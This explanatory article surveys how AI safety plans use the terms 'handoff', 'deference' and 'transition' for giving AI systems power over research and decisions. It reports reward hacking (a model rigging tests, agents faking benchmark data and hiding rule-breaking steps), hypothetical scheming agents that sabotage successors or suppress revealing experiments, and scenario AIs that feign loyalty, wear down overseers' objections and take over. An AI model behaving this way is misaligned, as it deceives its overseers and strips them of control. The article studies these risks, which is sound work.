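# "Handoff", "deference" and "transition": how plans for advanced AI describe giving up human control

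## Why safety researchers plan to give their work to AI systems

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its researchers work at companies that build these systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and at nonprofits, universities and government institutes. They are largely concerned with systems that do not exist yet, above all superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than all humans combined. A leading proposal for making superintelligence safe is for humans to build AI systems that can do the safety research, give them more and more of the work, and eventually step back. People who write about such plans call the stepping back a "handoff", or speak of "deferring" to AI systems, or of a "transition" to a world with very powerful AI.

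### Basic terms

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. It can fail in mundane ways, as when a programmer asks for code that passes a set of tests and the system rigs the tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites a finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in this way 45% of the time when the coding task was impossible.

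Automated alignment research is research on this problem done by AI systems. An agent, an AI system that carries out a long task on its own, might read the literature on lying in language models, devise a new way to train against it, run the experiment and write up the result.

A successor system is a more capable AI system that an earlier one designed or trained. Bowkis and colleagues describe an Agent N that works with human researchers on aligning its successor, Agent N+1. The agent and the researchers together estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then works on Agent N+2.

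A scheming system hides its own aims while appearing to cooperate. A commenter on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a 2025 post by the safety researcher Josh Clymer, imagined a system that would do six-month tasks safely and then turn against its developers once they asked it to create its successor. The commenter thought developers might be able to detect this intention. If they could not, the system's good record up to that point would be worthless as evidence.

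A corrigible system lets the humans in charge correct it, redirect it or shut it down. If its operators order it to halt a large experiment halfway through, it stops, even if the experiment was going well and it considers the order a mistake.

Lead time is the number of months a developer can spend on safety before a competitor catches up. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival could spend five months studying a worrying model and still be ahead.

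*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control: nobody controls the AI systems any longer, and people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. This can happen without a hostile AI system. The paper counts it as accidental loss of control when a society has depended on AI systems for so long that it has lost the skills to manage without them or cannot agree to switch them off.

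### The planners' reasoning

The first argument for the plan is about speed. AI systems can do research on AI, and better systems do it faster, so each gain in capability helps produce the next. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worried that this loop could accelerate rapidly while safety work still depended on people, who are slow and few. They would then run out of time unless the safety problem turned out to be small or developers held back significantly.

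The planners doubt that an arrangement in which AI systems do the research and humans check it can last. This is partly because a person can read only so many papers in a day, but mostly because the work would become too difficult for people to check. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI acknowledged that its alignment methods relied on people's ability to supervise AI, and that people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

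Bowkis and colleagues trace the difficulty to what they call fuzzy tasks. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, because experts can agree on whether the proof is correct. Deciding whether experiments on weaker models show that a stronger model is safe is a fuzzy task, and human judgement is systematically flawed on some fuzzy tasks. Researchers in other sciences correct such errors by testing their conclusions, but alignment researchers often cannot, because the test would be to deploy the stronger model and see whether it causes a catastrophe.

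The planners assume that a competitor is close behind the leading developer, and perhaps less careful, so every month of checking uses up part of a small lead. A company with a long lead could stop at some level of capability and let its human researchers catch up. Carlsmith observes that even where humans could still make the research safer, how much they actually did would depend on weighing small gains in safety against losses in competitiveness. The planners conclude that if AI systems are speeding up the development of more powerful AI, AI systems must do the safety work too.

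Carlsmith also gives a reason that has less to do with haste. Building an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. Humans who could build the aligned superintelligence unaided could therefore build the AI researcher too, and humans who couldn't might still be able to build the AI researcher, which might then help them build the superintelligence.

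In the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, developers build agents that can do practical alignment work, and confirm that these agents are not scheming. The developers then use the agents to gather evidence that each new generation is safe, and gradually automate more of the research. Once the agents outperform humans at every relevant task, the humans hand over primary responsibility for the research.

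The plan depends on the first generation of agents. If they are scheming and nobody notices, they can sabotage the work on their successors, and later generations inherit the flaws. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even without scheming. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers can see, so honest agents might still give their developers a persuasive but wrong safety assessment.

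The premise about time is also open to dispute, because it describes a choice that companies and governments are making. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September 2026 to slow its improvement of models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), argues that the companies could choose to stop, or others could stop them. Carlsmith agrees that restraint remains extremely important, but he doubts that the world will manage very much of it, and the plan is meant for a world that doesn't.

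### How far automation has gone

The most direct evidence on the speed of AI research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Over 11 weeks, METR's staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and they ruled out growth in computing power for training as the explanation. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), they guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

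The doubling is a central estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), and the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Outsiders cannot resolve this uncertainty because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

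A doubling of the pace of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour. Cotra (2026), who is on METR's staff but took no part in the assessment, estimates that speed-up in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on the product of two factors, the computing power used for training and the quality of the algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, the algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Improving algorithms requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, progress rises with the square root of labour, so the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or roughly four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, which raises the figure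 further.

Cotra's estimate is ten times, close to the twelve that Anthropic staff report informally. Thomas Kwa (2026), also of METR, had estimated a gain of more than two times from coding agents alone, because Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling. Both estimates are rough, but even half of Cotra's would matter for the planners' argument, because when research arrives at five times the old rate, much of it will go unchecked unless AI systems do much of the checking.

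Humans are still part of the process. Chan and Huamani quote METR's finding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress, now expect that to change soon. Their marker is the point at which a company would choose AI alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of the forecasters think this will likely happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down substantially.

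Safety research has begun to move to AI systems as well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (caving in to a user's beliefs) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour and received a score from a separate evaluator.

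The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed. For example, a method that raised a model's rate of honest answers from 40% to 70% had closed half of the gap. The evaluator combined three to five benchmarks so that a method scored zero overall if the result on any one of them stayed at its starting level.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed ideas for seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on each of the seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the winning agent method was the best of about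 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude only that people should choose the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine those methods.

The agents in the study produced far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. To supervise them, the researchers made each agent write a short paper before training and used another copy of Claude to compare the paper with the code. They found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents had built training data to imitate the benchmark, and others had concealed a step that broke the rules.

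Chen and colleagues picked these failures partly because they have public benchmarks, which makes the work comparatively safe to automate. METR's estimate also concerns tasks with clear answers. The evidence from late 2026 is therefore good for work that people can score, but there is much less of it for fuzzy judgements, where humans would depend on AI systems most.

### From "automated alignment researcher" to "handoff"

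The plan predates the terms now used for it. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" as a step towards aligning superintelligence within four years. Leike said on the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that the team would then ask this artificial researcher to figure out how to align superintelligence.

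OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when both of its leaders had announced they were leaving. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to the promised share. They also said the company's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

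The plan continued after the team ended, but the terms for it changed. OpenAI's phrase from 2023 names a machine, and humans keep roughly the same role, giving the machine its assignments. In 2025, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* used "passing the buck" to mean that humans replace themselves with AI agents. Carlsmith wrote that same year of "hand-off", meaning that humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of the research. He treated this as different from having an AI researcher as good as the best human experts, since people might go on supervising such a system for a long time. In 2026, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny wrote about "deferring" to AI systems, and Daniel Kokotajlo distinguished two kinds of "handoff", one of trust and one of decisions.

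In three years, planners went from using words for a tool to using words for a change in who does the work and who decides. The newer words, "handoff", "deference" and "transition", all describe a process that could be gradual or sudden, partial or complete, temporary or permanent. Can a reader tell from these words what people would be giving up, and whether they could get it back?

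## Handoff: entrusting AI systems with power, decisions or both

A handoff happens when people put AI systems in a position of trust, let them make decisions, or both. The usual example is an AI company that hands off to its own systems. Those systems might choose between research agendas, decide how to develop and release their successors, and manage the company's relations with governments, clients and competitors.

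The distinction between trust and decisions comes from *Types of Handoff to AIs*, which Daniel Kokotajlo posted in March 2026 as a rough draft for comment. Kokotajlo is a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI. He thought decision-makers should keep track of whether and when they are handing off to AI systems. He also expected handoff to become a heated political topic, so that anyone with a plan for advanced AI would have to explain what kind of handoff it involved.

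In a trust-handoff, people reach a point where AI systems could do them grave harm, and they rely on the systems not to. In a decision-handoff, people let AI systems make decisions in practice. A human may still have to approve each decision, but if that human basically does whatever the system recommends, Kokotajlo considers the system to be the one deciding.

### Small and large cases

Both kinds of handoff already happen on a small scale, and Kokotajlo gives an example of each from programming. In his small trust-handoff, a programmer uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write most of a codebase. Anthropic's security tests indicate that the agent could have hidden vulnerabilities in the code without the programmer noticing, but the programmer thinks it probably didn't and carries on. In his small decision-handoff, the programmer stops choosing file structures, types in a high-level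 goal and accepts each suggestion with a keystroke, rejecting only those that look absurd at a two-second glance.

For the large versions, he uses *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from his group about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In one of its two endings, the company races ahead and AI systems take over the world, and in the other, the company slows down.

By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain is running many thousands of copies of a system called Agent-4 across its data centres. Agent-4 is better than any human at coding and computer security, has helped to secure the network it runs on, and regularly advises the company's leaders on strategy. They now ask it to design and align its successor, Agent-5. Agent-4 appears loyal, but if it isn't, it and its descendants could plausibly end up controlling the whole world. The leaders still give the orders, so this is only a trust-handoff.

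The large decision-handoff happens in July 2028, in the ending where the company slows down. The United States now has an army of superintelligent systems called Safer-4, whose specification requires them to obey a human Oversight Committee. Safer-4 has negotiated a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart and put it into effect, and the committee did not object. Whenever members had objected in the past, Safer-4 had patiently explained why they were wrong until they agreed, so their objections had only caused delay.

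The committee may well be right to approve the treaty, since Safer-4 is much wiser than its members. But a long record of approvals is poor evidence that humans are deciding. The record would look the same whether the members weighed each proposal or had stopped reading them, and we can't tell from it whether they would recognise a bad treaty.

When Kokotajlo uses either term without qualification, he means the large version. On a scenario diagram, "Trust Handoff" marks the time when some set of AI systems has become smart enough and received enough power that it could plausibly take over the world if it tried. "Decision Handoff" marks the time when AI systems are steering the overall course of society.

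### How one kind can occur without the other

Kokotajlo compares decision-handoff to a child king who trusts his Grand Vizier to manage the kingdom. The king's word is still law, and he could stop a war by forbidding it. But an outsider trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour, ban a new religion or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind and mostly ignore the king. One can therefore test who is making a decision by asking whose views one would need to know to forecast it. By this test, humans may no longer be making the decisions even if they keep every formal power to overrule them.

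A vizier could also decide everything and still be unable to seize the throne, if enough loyal guards were watching him. Similarly, AI systems could make all the important decisions while other AI systems and humans monitored them so expertly that any takeover attempt would fail. Kokotajlo finds this possible but hard to imagine, so he tends to think of decision-handoff as the more intense form, which comes some time after trust-handoff.

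Trust-handoff without decision-handoff is much easier to picture. In the ending of *AI 2027* where AI systems take over, Kokotajlo puts the trust-handoff at around September 2027, which is also roughly the point of no return. For at least several months after that, chief executives and politicians still argue about what to do and issue orders, which the systems obey because they are pretending to be loyal. In the other ending, the systems really are loyal, and the period in which humans still decide lasts longer. Humans are making the decisions during those months in both endings, and an executive would have trouble telling which one she was in.

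A second comparison shows why people might trust an AI system and still not want it to decide. Suppose the board of a fast-growing nonprofit is looking for a chief executive. Some candidates might lie to the board, scheme to remove their rivals from it and eventually make themselves impossible to fire. Even a candidate who would never do any of this, and would always obey the board's orders, might have different values or a greater appetite for risk, and take the organisation in a direction the board never intended. An AI system could likewise be honest, obedient and unwilling to seize power, yet have different long-term goals from the people it works for.

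A commenter on the post listed three conditions for a full decision-handoff to go well. The AI systems must be wise and competent even at tasks that are extremely hard to check, such as deciding an AI company's safety strategy. They must actually be trying to do what people want on those tasks. And they must not be seeking power for their own ends. The commenter suspected that the first two might be the larger obstacles in practice. Only the third condition concerns trust in Kokotajlo's sense, so a company that had established this trust by showing that its systems were not scheming would still need to show that they met the first two.

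As a first approximation, Kokotajlo thinks people should hand off trust to AI systems only if the systems are trustworthy, but he allows for exceptions when the alternatives are worse. For example, if an arms race towards superintelligence were about to escalate into a world war, people might want better decision-makers than themselves and have no way to hand off decisions without also handing off trust. Trust-handoff could also make agreements enforceable. The United States and China might want to promise to respect each other's sovereignty for ever. Neither can rely on the other's future leaders to keep that promise, but both might rely on AI systems trained to keep it. The commenter with the three conditions went further, arguing that handing off trust could well be right even when there was a serious chance that the systems were scheming, if the other options were worse. Kokotajlo replied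 that he had acknowledged this possibility and that they did not disagree much in substance.

He forecasts that powerful people in charge of AI programmes will hand off trust too early and decisions too late. AI systems might control their own data centres and have permission to improve themselves, so they could take over if they tried. Meanwhile, humans might insist on approving decisions that the systems would make faster and better. He calls this the worst of both worlds, though he isn't confident that it would be a mistake. If the systems were trustworthy but had somewhat different goals, as in the case of the chief executive, it would make sense for humans to keep making the decisions.

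One reader complained that the distinction seemed practically meaningless until this forecast appeared near the end. Kokotajlo answered that he also needed the distinction for arguments with other planners. If he tells someone that their plan is to hand off to AI as soon as possible, he expects them to reply that the AI will still be in the data centre and humans will still make all the important decisions. If he says instead that their plan is to hand off trust as soon as possible, that reply no longer addresses his criticism.

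### Decisions made on an AI system's briefings

Another commenter proposed a third category, "epistemic handoff", where "epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief. The commenter thought it started to feel like a decision-handoff in disguise if a president makes all his own decisions but bases them on briefings and analyses from Agent-4.

How far this is a handoff depends on what else the president knows. If Agent-4 chooses the facts, describes the options and estimates their consequences, an outsider who wants to forecast the president's choice should study Agent-4, and by the test of the king and vizier the decision has passed to Agent-4. If the president also reads reports from human analysts who disagree with Agent-4, and has time to compare them, his own views matter again. Presidents have always depended on briefings, but their briefers work for rival agencies that have reasons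 to expose one another's errors. A president who relied on a single AI system would lose that protection.

Epistemic handoff is also harder to detect than the approval of a treaty, where the Oversight Committee's members at least know that Safer-4 wrote the text. A president who has read a good briefing may believe that he reached its conclusion himself, and a log of who approved what would not show otherwise.

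### Seven dimensions of a single handoff

Handoffs differ in more than trust and decisions. Suppose an AI company lets its AI systems choose its research agenda. Every Monday the systems read the latest results, rank forty proposed experiments and assign the company's computing power to the best ones. A research director sees the list and can remove experiments from it. The table uses this imaginary company to illustrate seven dimensions along which handoffs differ.

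| Dimension | Question | In this company |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | How badly could the systems harm people if they wanted to? | They could starve the experiments most likely to expose a flaw in them. |
| Decision-making | How closely do humans still examine the decisions? | The director spends twenty minutes on the list and removes about one item a month. |
| Scale | Who has handed off? | One company. No government or rival has joined it. |
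| Scope | Which decisions do the systems make? | The research agenda, but not releases, hiring or lobbying. |
| Capability | How capable are the systems? | They judge proposals about as well as the director does. |
| Reversibility | How easily could humans reverse the handoff? | Easily in the first month, less so after the people who used to set the agenda have left. |
| Transparency | Who knows about the handoff? | The research staff know. The board has heard only of "AI-assisted planning". |

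The director's twenty minutes are enough to show that a decision-handoff has happened, because anyone who wanted to forecast next month's experiments would study the systems rather than the director.

Letting AI systems rank research proposals takes more trust than it appears to, even though it gives them no access to weapons or bank accounts. A system that was hiding its own aims could give a low rank to every experiment that might reveal them, with a plausible reason each time, so that nobody ran those experiments. A director who saw forty good proposals could not tell what was missing without reading the rejected ones too.

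The effect of a wider scope depends on which decisions the company adds. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a later forum post that builds on Kokotajlo's distinction, separates a company's internal decisions (research, safety and deployment) from its external ones (relations with governments and the public, and philanthropy). The imaginary company has handed off some of its internal decisions. If it also let the same systems decide which test results to send to regulators, they would control both what the company learns about them and what outsiders learn from the company. If the company made only one of these handoffs, someone would still be in a position to notice a problem.

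Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues for deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research and strategy, because less capable systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. The company in the example would therefore stop upgrading its agenda-setting systems once they did the job adequately. But nobody knows exactly which abilities the job requires, so the minimum is uncertain.

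Scale measures how many people take part in the handoff, which can differ greatly from how many it endangers. When OpenBrain asks Agent-4 to design its successor, only one company takes part, but everyone is endangered. The epilogue of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a sequel in which the world delays superintelligence by treaty, is at the other extreme. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, humans there hand off control only once they are certain that the AI systems are fully aligned. The people at risk in that story have governments that agreed to the treaty, whereas people outside OpenBrain have no such say and, without transparency, would not know about the handoff.

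### Delegation, automation and handoff

A reader asked Kokotajlo whether "hand off" meant delegating or a full transfer, and what role accountability played. He doesn't mention accountability in either of his definitions, and most people would call his small-scale examples delegation.

In ordinary delegation, a manager assigns a task, checks the result and takes responsibility for it. An engineer who asks an agent to make a program run faster, then measures the speed and reads the changes, has delegated. If she makes the same request but accepts whatever the agent writes without checking it, she has made a small decision-handoff. Kokotajlo describes this as a scale of how much latitude the AI has. An autonomous drone that fights with no human involved is near one end. Towards the other end is an AI system that needs approval from people who hold fairly strong opinions, put real effort into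 thinking and veto anything that looks bad. If they think even harder, the arrangement no longer counts as handing off the decision.

People can remain accountable for decisions they have handed to AI systems, so a plan to keep humans accountable does not ensure that humans will decide. The engineer's employer will blame her for a failure whether or not she read the code, and the voters in *AI 2027* could blame the Oversight Committee for a treaty that its members did not write.

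Automation concerns who does the work, and it is separate from handing over responsibility. In the 2026 experiment on ten alignment failures, Claude agents did nearly all the work of searching for remedies, but people had picked the failures and set the rules. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise, the two are also separate steps, and primary responsibility is handed over only after a period of gradual automation.

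Carlsmith separates the two most carefully in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, reserving "hand-off" for the point where humans no longer matter to the research, though they may still play an important role in other forms of safety. Until then, keeping people involved would not necessarily slow the systems down. The systems could continue the research while people evaluated the work as it came out and intervened only when they found a problem, provided they found it before it was too late.

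In a later comment, Carlsmith wrote that a handoff isn't necessary until humans can no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research. That point may come after AI systems match the best human researchers, because people could still evaluate the work or provide expensive but trusted supervision.

Carlsmith's condition is demanding, and the word "meaningfully" leaves room for dispute. A reviewer who catches one serious error in a thousand papers is contributing something. Whether a company would wait for her depends on what it would lose by waiting. The alignment roadmap published with *AI 2040* assumes a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. According to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, the roadmap's default advice is to hand off as soon as the AI systems are sufficiently aligned and capable enough to manage the work, because they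 would be much faster than people. A company that followed this advice might remove the reviewer while she was still useful.

Carlsmith and Kokotajlo use "handoff" to mean different things. People at a company might review every paper an AI system writes, and catch real mistakes, even though the system could already take over the company's data centres. No hand-off would have occurred by Carlsmith's definition, but Kokotajlo's trust-handoff would be complete. The company could announce that it had not handed off, which would be correct in Carlsmith's sense but dangerously wrong in Kokotajlo's.

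### Handoffs in hospitals and cockpits

"Handoff" had an ordinary professional meaning long before AI researchers adopted it. When a hospital changes shifts, the outgoing doctor tells the incoming one how ill each patient is, what treatment they are receiving and what to watch for overnight. In many hospitals, the incoming doctor then repeats the main points back. Pilots use a shorter exchange, in which the pilot giving up the controls announces it, the other confirms that she has them, and the first acknowledges this. This keeps both pilots from flying the aircraft at once, or from each assuming that the other is flying it.

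In both professions, the person handing off knows who is taking over. A company that hands off to an AI system can at least name the model. An outgoing doctor also knows that the colleague taking over has a licence and similar training, and the doctor is competent to judge that colleague's work. Planners propose to hand off to AI systems at about the time when people are losing the ability to judge such systems' work. The receiving system may also change, since Agent-4's main task is to build Agent-5.

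Recipients can confirm that they have received decisions, but hardly that they have received trust. A company's board could resolve that the AI systems will set the research agenda from the first of March, and everyone would know when the handoff took place. A trust-handoff depends partly on what the systems can do, and a system can acquire a dangerous ability during training, before anyone has tested for it, so the handoff may happen without any announcement. Asking the system to acknowledge it would not help much, because a scheming system would give the same answer as an honest one.

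People who hand control to AI systems may not be able to take it back, because that depends on whether the systems cooperate and whether people have kept the necessary skills. A handoff between pilots is easier to reverse. The co-pilot can return the controls in seconds because the captain is still in her seat and still knows how to fly.

The people most at risk from a handoff to AI take no part in it, just as patients and passengers don't choose who takes over. Patients and passengers rely on professional standards, investigators and courts, but the equivalent arrangements for AI companies are much less developed.

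In Kokotajlo's own example, a hospital lets an AI system make many of the decisions about a patient's health because of evidence that it is more competent than the doctors and nurses. This is also a trust-handoff, because the system could easily kill patients if it decided to. It is more like replacing the staff than changing shifts, since the doctors do not expect to take the decisions back.

### The objection that the term is slippery

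The main criticism of Kokotajlo's terms came from a forum user called Onni, who found both slippery. Kokotajlo had written that in an ideal world humanity might never hand off trust, thanks to some scheme in which AI systems watch one another. But he also placed a system of checks and balances at one end of the range of trust-handoffs. In that system, diverse models from different companies monitor each other and could do harm only if they all colluded. Onni asked whether such a scheme was a trust-handoff or a way to avoid one. Without a line between the two, nobody could show that a prediction of trust-handoff by a certain date was wrong.

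Kokotajlo had said that both kinds of handoff are spectra and that he treats them as binary only for ease of communication. Onni thought the binary treatment did real damage because it turned a matter of degree into an event at a point in time. If one person says that people should never hand off trust and another says that doing so is inevitable, it is hard to tell whether they disagree.

The vagueness also makes it easy to defend a strong claim by retreating to a weak one, which philosophers call a motte-and-bailey. The strong claim is that humanity will inevitably carry out a very risky handoff. When challenged, a speaker can retreat to the weak claim that the AI systems in an automated economy could surely take over if they all suddenly coordinated, then return to the strong claim once the listener agrees. Onni thought people could do this without noticing.

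A public dispute in late 2026 over "handoverism" shows how easily the small and large meanings are confused. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines handoverism as the belief that humanity should hand ultimate control over the future of the species to an all-powerful AI. Handoverism is an opinion about what should happen, whereas "handoff" names the act and can be used by people who oppose it. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that executives at rival companies were objecting to an opinion widely held at Anthropic, that people should give up "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, called this framing uncharitable. He wrote that of course AI systems will hold some decision-making power, and that his own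 Claude Code session already did.

Mowshowitz was right about the small case, but the executives were worried about the large one, and the word "some" covers both. He was not using the small case to excuse the large one, though. In the same post, he argues that not building superintelligent systems is the only plan he knows of that avoids letting AI systems take charge and isn't at least as bad as letting them do so.

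Onni compares AI systems with employees. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and boards and shareholders spend relatively little time overseeing most companies. If all the employees of companies and governments coordinated, they could expropriate the shareholders. On Kokotajlo's definition, shareholders have therefore handed off trust to the working class. Onni found this description unnatural because society's incentives weigh heavily against such a revolt, and worried that the word "trust" carried misleading implications.

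The comparison does show that much of ordinary life easily meets the condition "they could harm us if they all coordinated". It is more apt for many different AI systems that monitor each other than for Agent-4. Employees have different interests, and they could hardly plan a general revolt in secret. Thousands of copies of one model have had the same training, so if one has a hidden aim, the others probably share it and may not need to persuade each other. Calling both situations a trust-handoff hides this difference, which is the one that matters most for safety.

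When asked for better terms, Onni suggested talking about the inverse of handoff, meaning how much oversight there is, how carefully people have designed the checks and balances, and how far power is concentrated in one AI rather than spread across competing ones. People already discuss human power this way. Citizens may be tempted to remove the checks on an effective leader, and a board may be reluctant to interfere with a brilliant chief executive.

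This vocabulary has a practical advantage because outsiders can measure oversight. A regulator could count the hours people spend on review and how often they overturn a decision. But these measures don't account for how capable the system is. A twenty-minute review that is enough for a weak system may be worthless for a strong one, so a company could keep its oversight constant, report this accurately and still drift into a trust-handoff as its models improved. Kokotajlo made a related point to a commenter who thought trust-handoff might just mean giving up on control. He replied that people might already have given up on control in early 2026, but they had not handed off trust, because the systems were still too weak to take over.

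Kokotajlo accepted much of the criticism. He liked the comparison with the working class and said it left him somewhat dissatisfied with his own proposal, which his group had not yet decided to adopt. He did not accept that the concepts were unfalsifiable but agreed that it would be nice if they were easier to measure.

Onni had also doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that felt like handing off trust. The *AI 2040* roadmap expects much the same of AI companies. Its plan contains a "handoff point", at which a company puts AI systems in charge of developing their successors, handling outside threats and making strategic decisions. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* reports the roadmap's guess that companies will not hand off deliberately, but will keep making their models more capable, so that the handoff happens in practice as humans become too slow to follow developments.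 The roadmap considers this a bad strategy. It wants companies to measure the relevant thresholds, monitor when they are crossing them, and put AI systems in charge on purpose if that is still better than the other options.

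## Deference: letting AI systems judge what humans cannot check

A patient who cannot assess the evidence for a medicine, but takes it because her doctor recommends it, is deferring to the doctor. Philosophers call this epistemic deference because it concerns what to believe. Plans for advanced AI use the word more broadly. In these plans, people who defer to AI systems act on the systems' judgement without checking it, and also leave safety work and strategy to the systems.

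### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about how a person should treat an expert's judgment. Preemptionists hold that it should replace the reasons the person already has, while defenders of the total evidence view hold that it should be added to them as one more reason, though often a weighty one. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies both views to AI systems that are more reliable than human experts in some field.

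The main argument for preemptionism is the expert's track record. Suppose an AI system misreads 50 of every 1,000 scans, a doctor misreads 100, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 140 scans, and the system will be right on 95 of those. If the doctor overrules it on half of the disagreements, chosen at random, errors rise from 50 to about 75. She does better by ignoring her own opinion, unless she can recognise the 45 scans on which she is right and the system is wrong.

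Lange thinks she often has one, and that preemptionism would make her discard it. An AI system may have missed something that she knows, but its success encourages her to assume that it has taken everything into account. It also shows few of the signs that reveal a bad human expert, such as hesitation or incoherence. If it gives a verdict without explaining it, she loses her own reasons and gets none in return.

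He therefore proposes that people defer to a proven system by default, but hold back or reconsider if the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable human or AI system disagrees, or if the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In most cases, Lange's doctor does what a preemptionist would do and accepts the system's reading. But she has to keep thinking about the scans to notice the exceptions, which helps preserve her skill. Because somebody has to be able to tell when the system is wrong, Lange also has an argument for human oversight that doesn't depend on accountability or other moral values. He thinks few current AI systems deserve even this conditional deference. Narrow medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical trials come closest.

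Whichever view the doctor takes, she can stop deferring. She can send the scan to a colleague, go back to reading scans herself, or learn from the patients' later health who was right. AI safety planners want to defer to AI systems on questions where people may not be able to do any of these things.

### Clymer's three ways to pass the buck

Josh Clymer describes three ways a company could leave the remaining safety work to AI systems. In a one-time handoff, it builds a system that does everything still needed to create safe superintelligence. In an iterated handoff, it builds a system that only has to produce a more capable successor, which then does the same. In the third, it builds an adviser and asks the adviser whether to trust it with either task. Clymer compares the company to a chief executive staffing an important project, who could hire an experienced manager, hire a recruiter to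 find one, or ask a credible friend who thinks he is right for the job.

The iterated handoff, which resembles the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise, requires the least from the first system. With an adviser, humans still make the final decision, which makes this look like the most cautious choice, but the company's staff would be asking it a question they could not answer themselves. They would therefore have little basis for rejecting a confident yes, and a scheming adviser would recommend itself. Clymer wants companies to combine the strategies, and their researchers to understand what the later tasks involve before relying on an adviser's opinion.

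In his view, a company has "passed the buck" once AI agents do most of its software research and human oversight makes little difference to safety. He imagines agents that complete 10,000 four-hour tasks every day, as much work as 5,000 people could do in an eight-hour day. Even if a researcher still had to approve each deployment, the approval would be a formality.

Clymer argues that passing the buck improves safety if the agents are more capable and more trustworthy than the people they replace. A company could test capability by removing a year's safety research from a system's training data and checking whether the system rediscovers the results. Trustworthiness is harder to establish, and Clymer offers four arguments that a company might combine. The agents may not be faking good behaviour, in which case they will probably try to stay safe. They may watch one another so closely that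 they could not organise a revolt. They may already have done so much supervised research on whether to pass the buck that further human work would hardly change the answer. The company could also give them incentives similar to those of its employees, such as a share of future profits.

Clymer compares the agents with human researchers, who also have mixed motives and sometimes tell their colleagues what they want to hear. This standard is easier to meet than perfect alignment. But people have far more experience judging other people than judging AI systems, and Clymer agrees that the checks on AI should be much stricter for that reason.

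### Greenblatt and Stastny's proposal

A more detailed proposal came in February 2026 from Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to get useful work from AI systems that may be hostile. They define deferring as having AI systems do virtually all the work of building more capable and better-aligned successors, handling outside dangers such as a reckless competitor, and making strategic decisions. They mostly assume that developers have dealt with scheming separately, and ask what else the systems would need.

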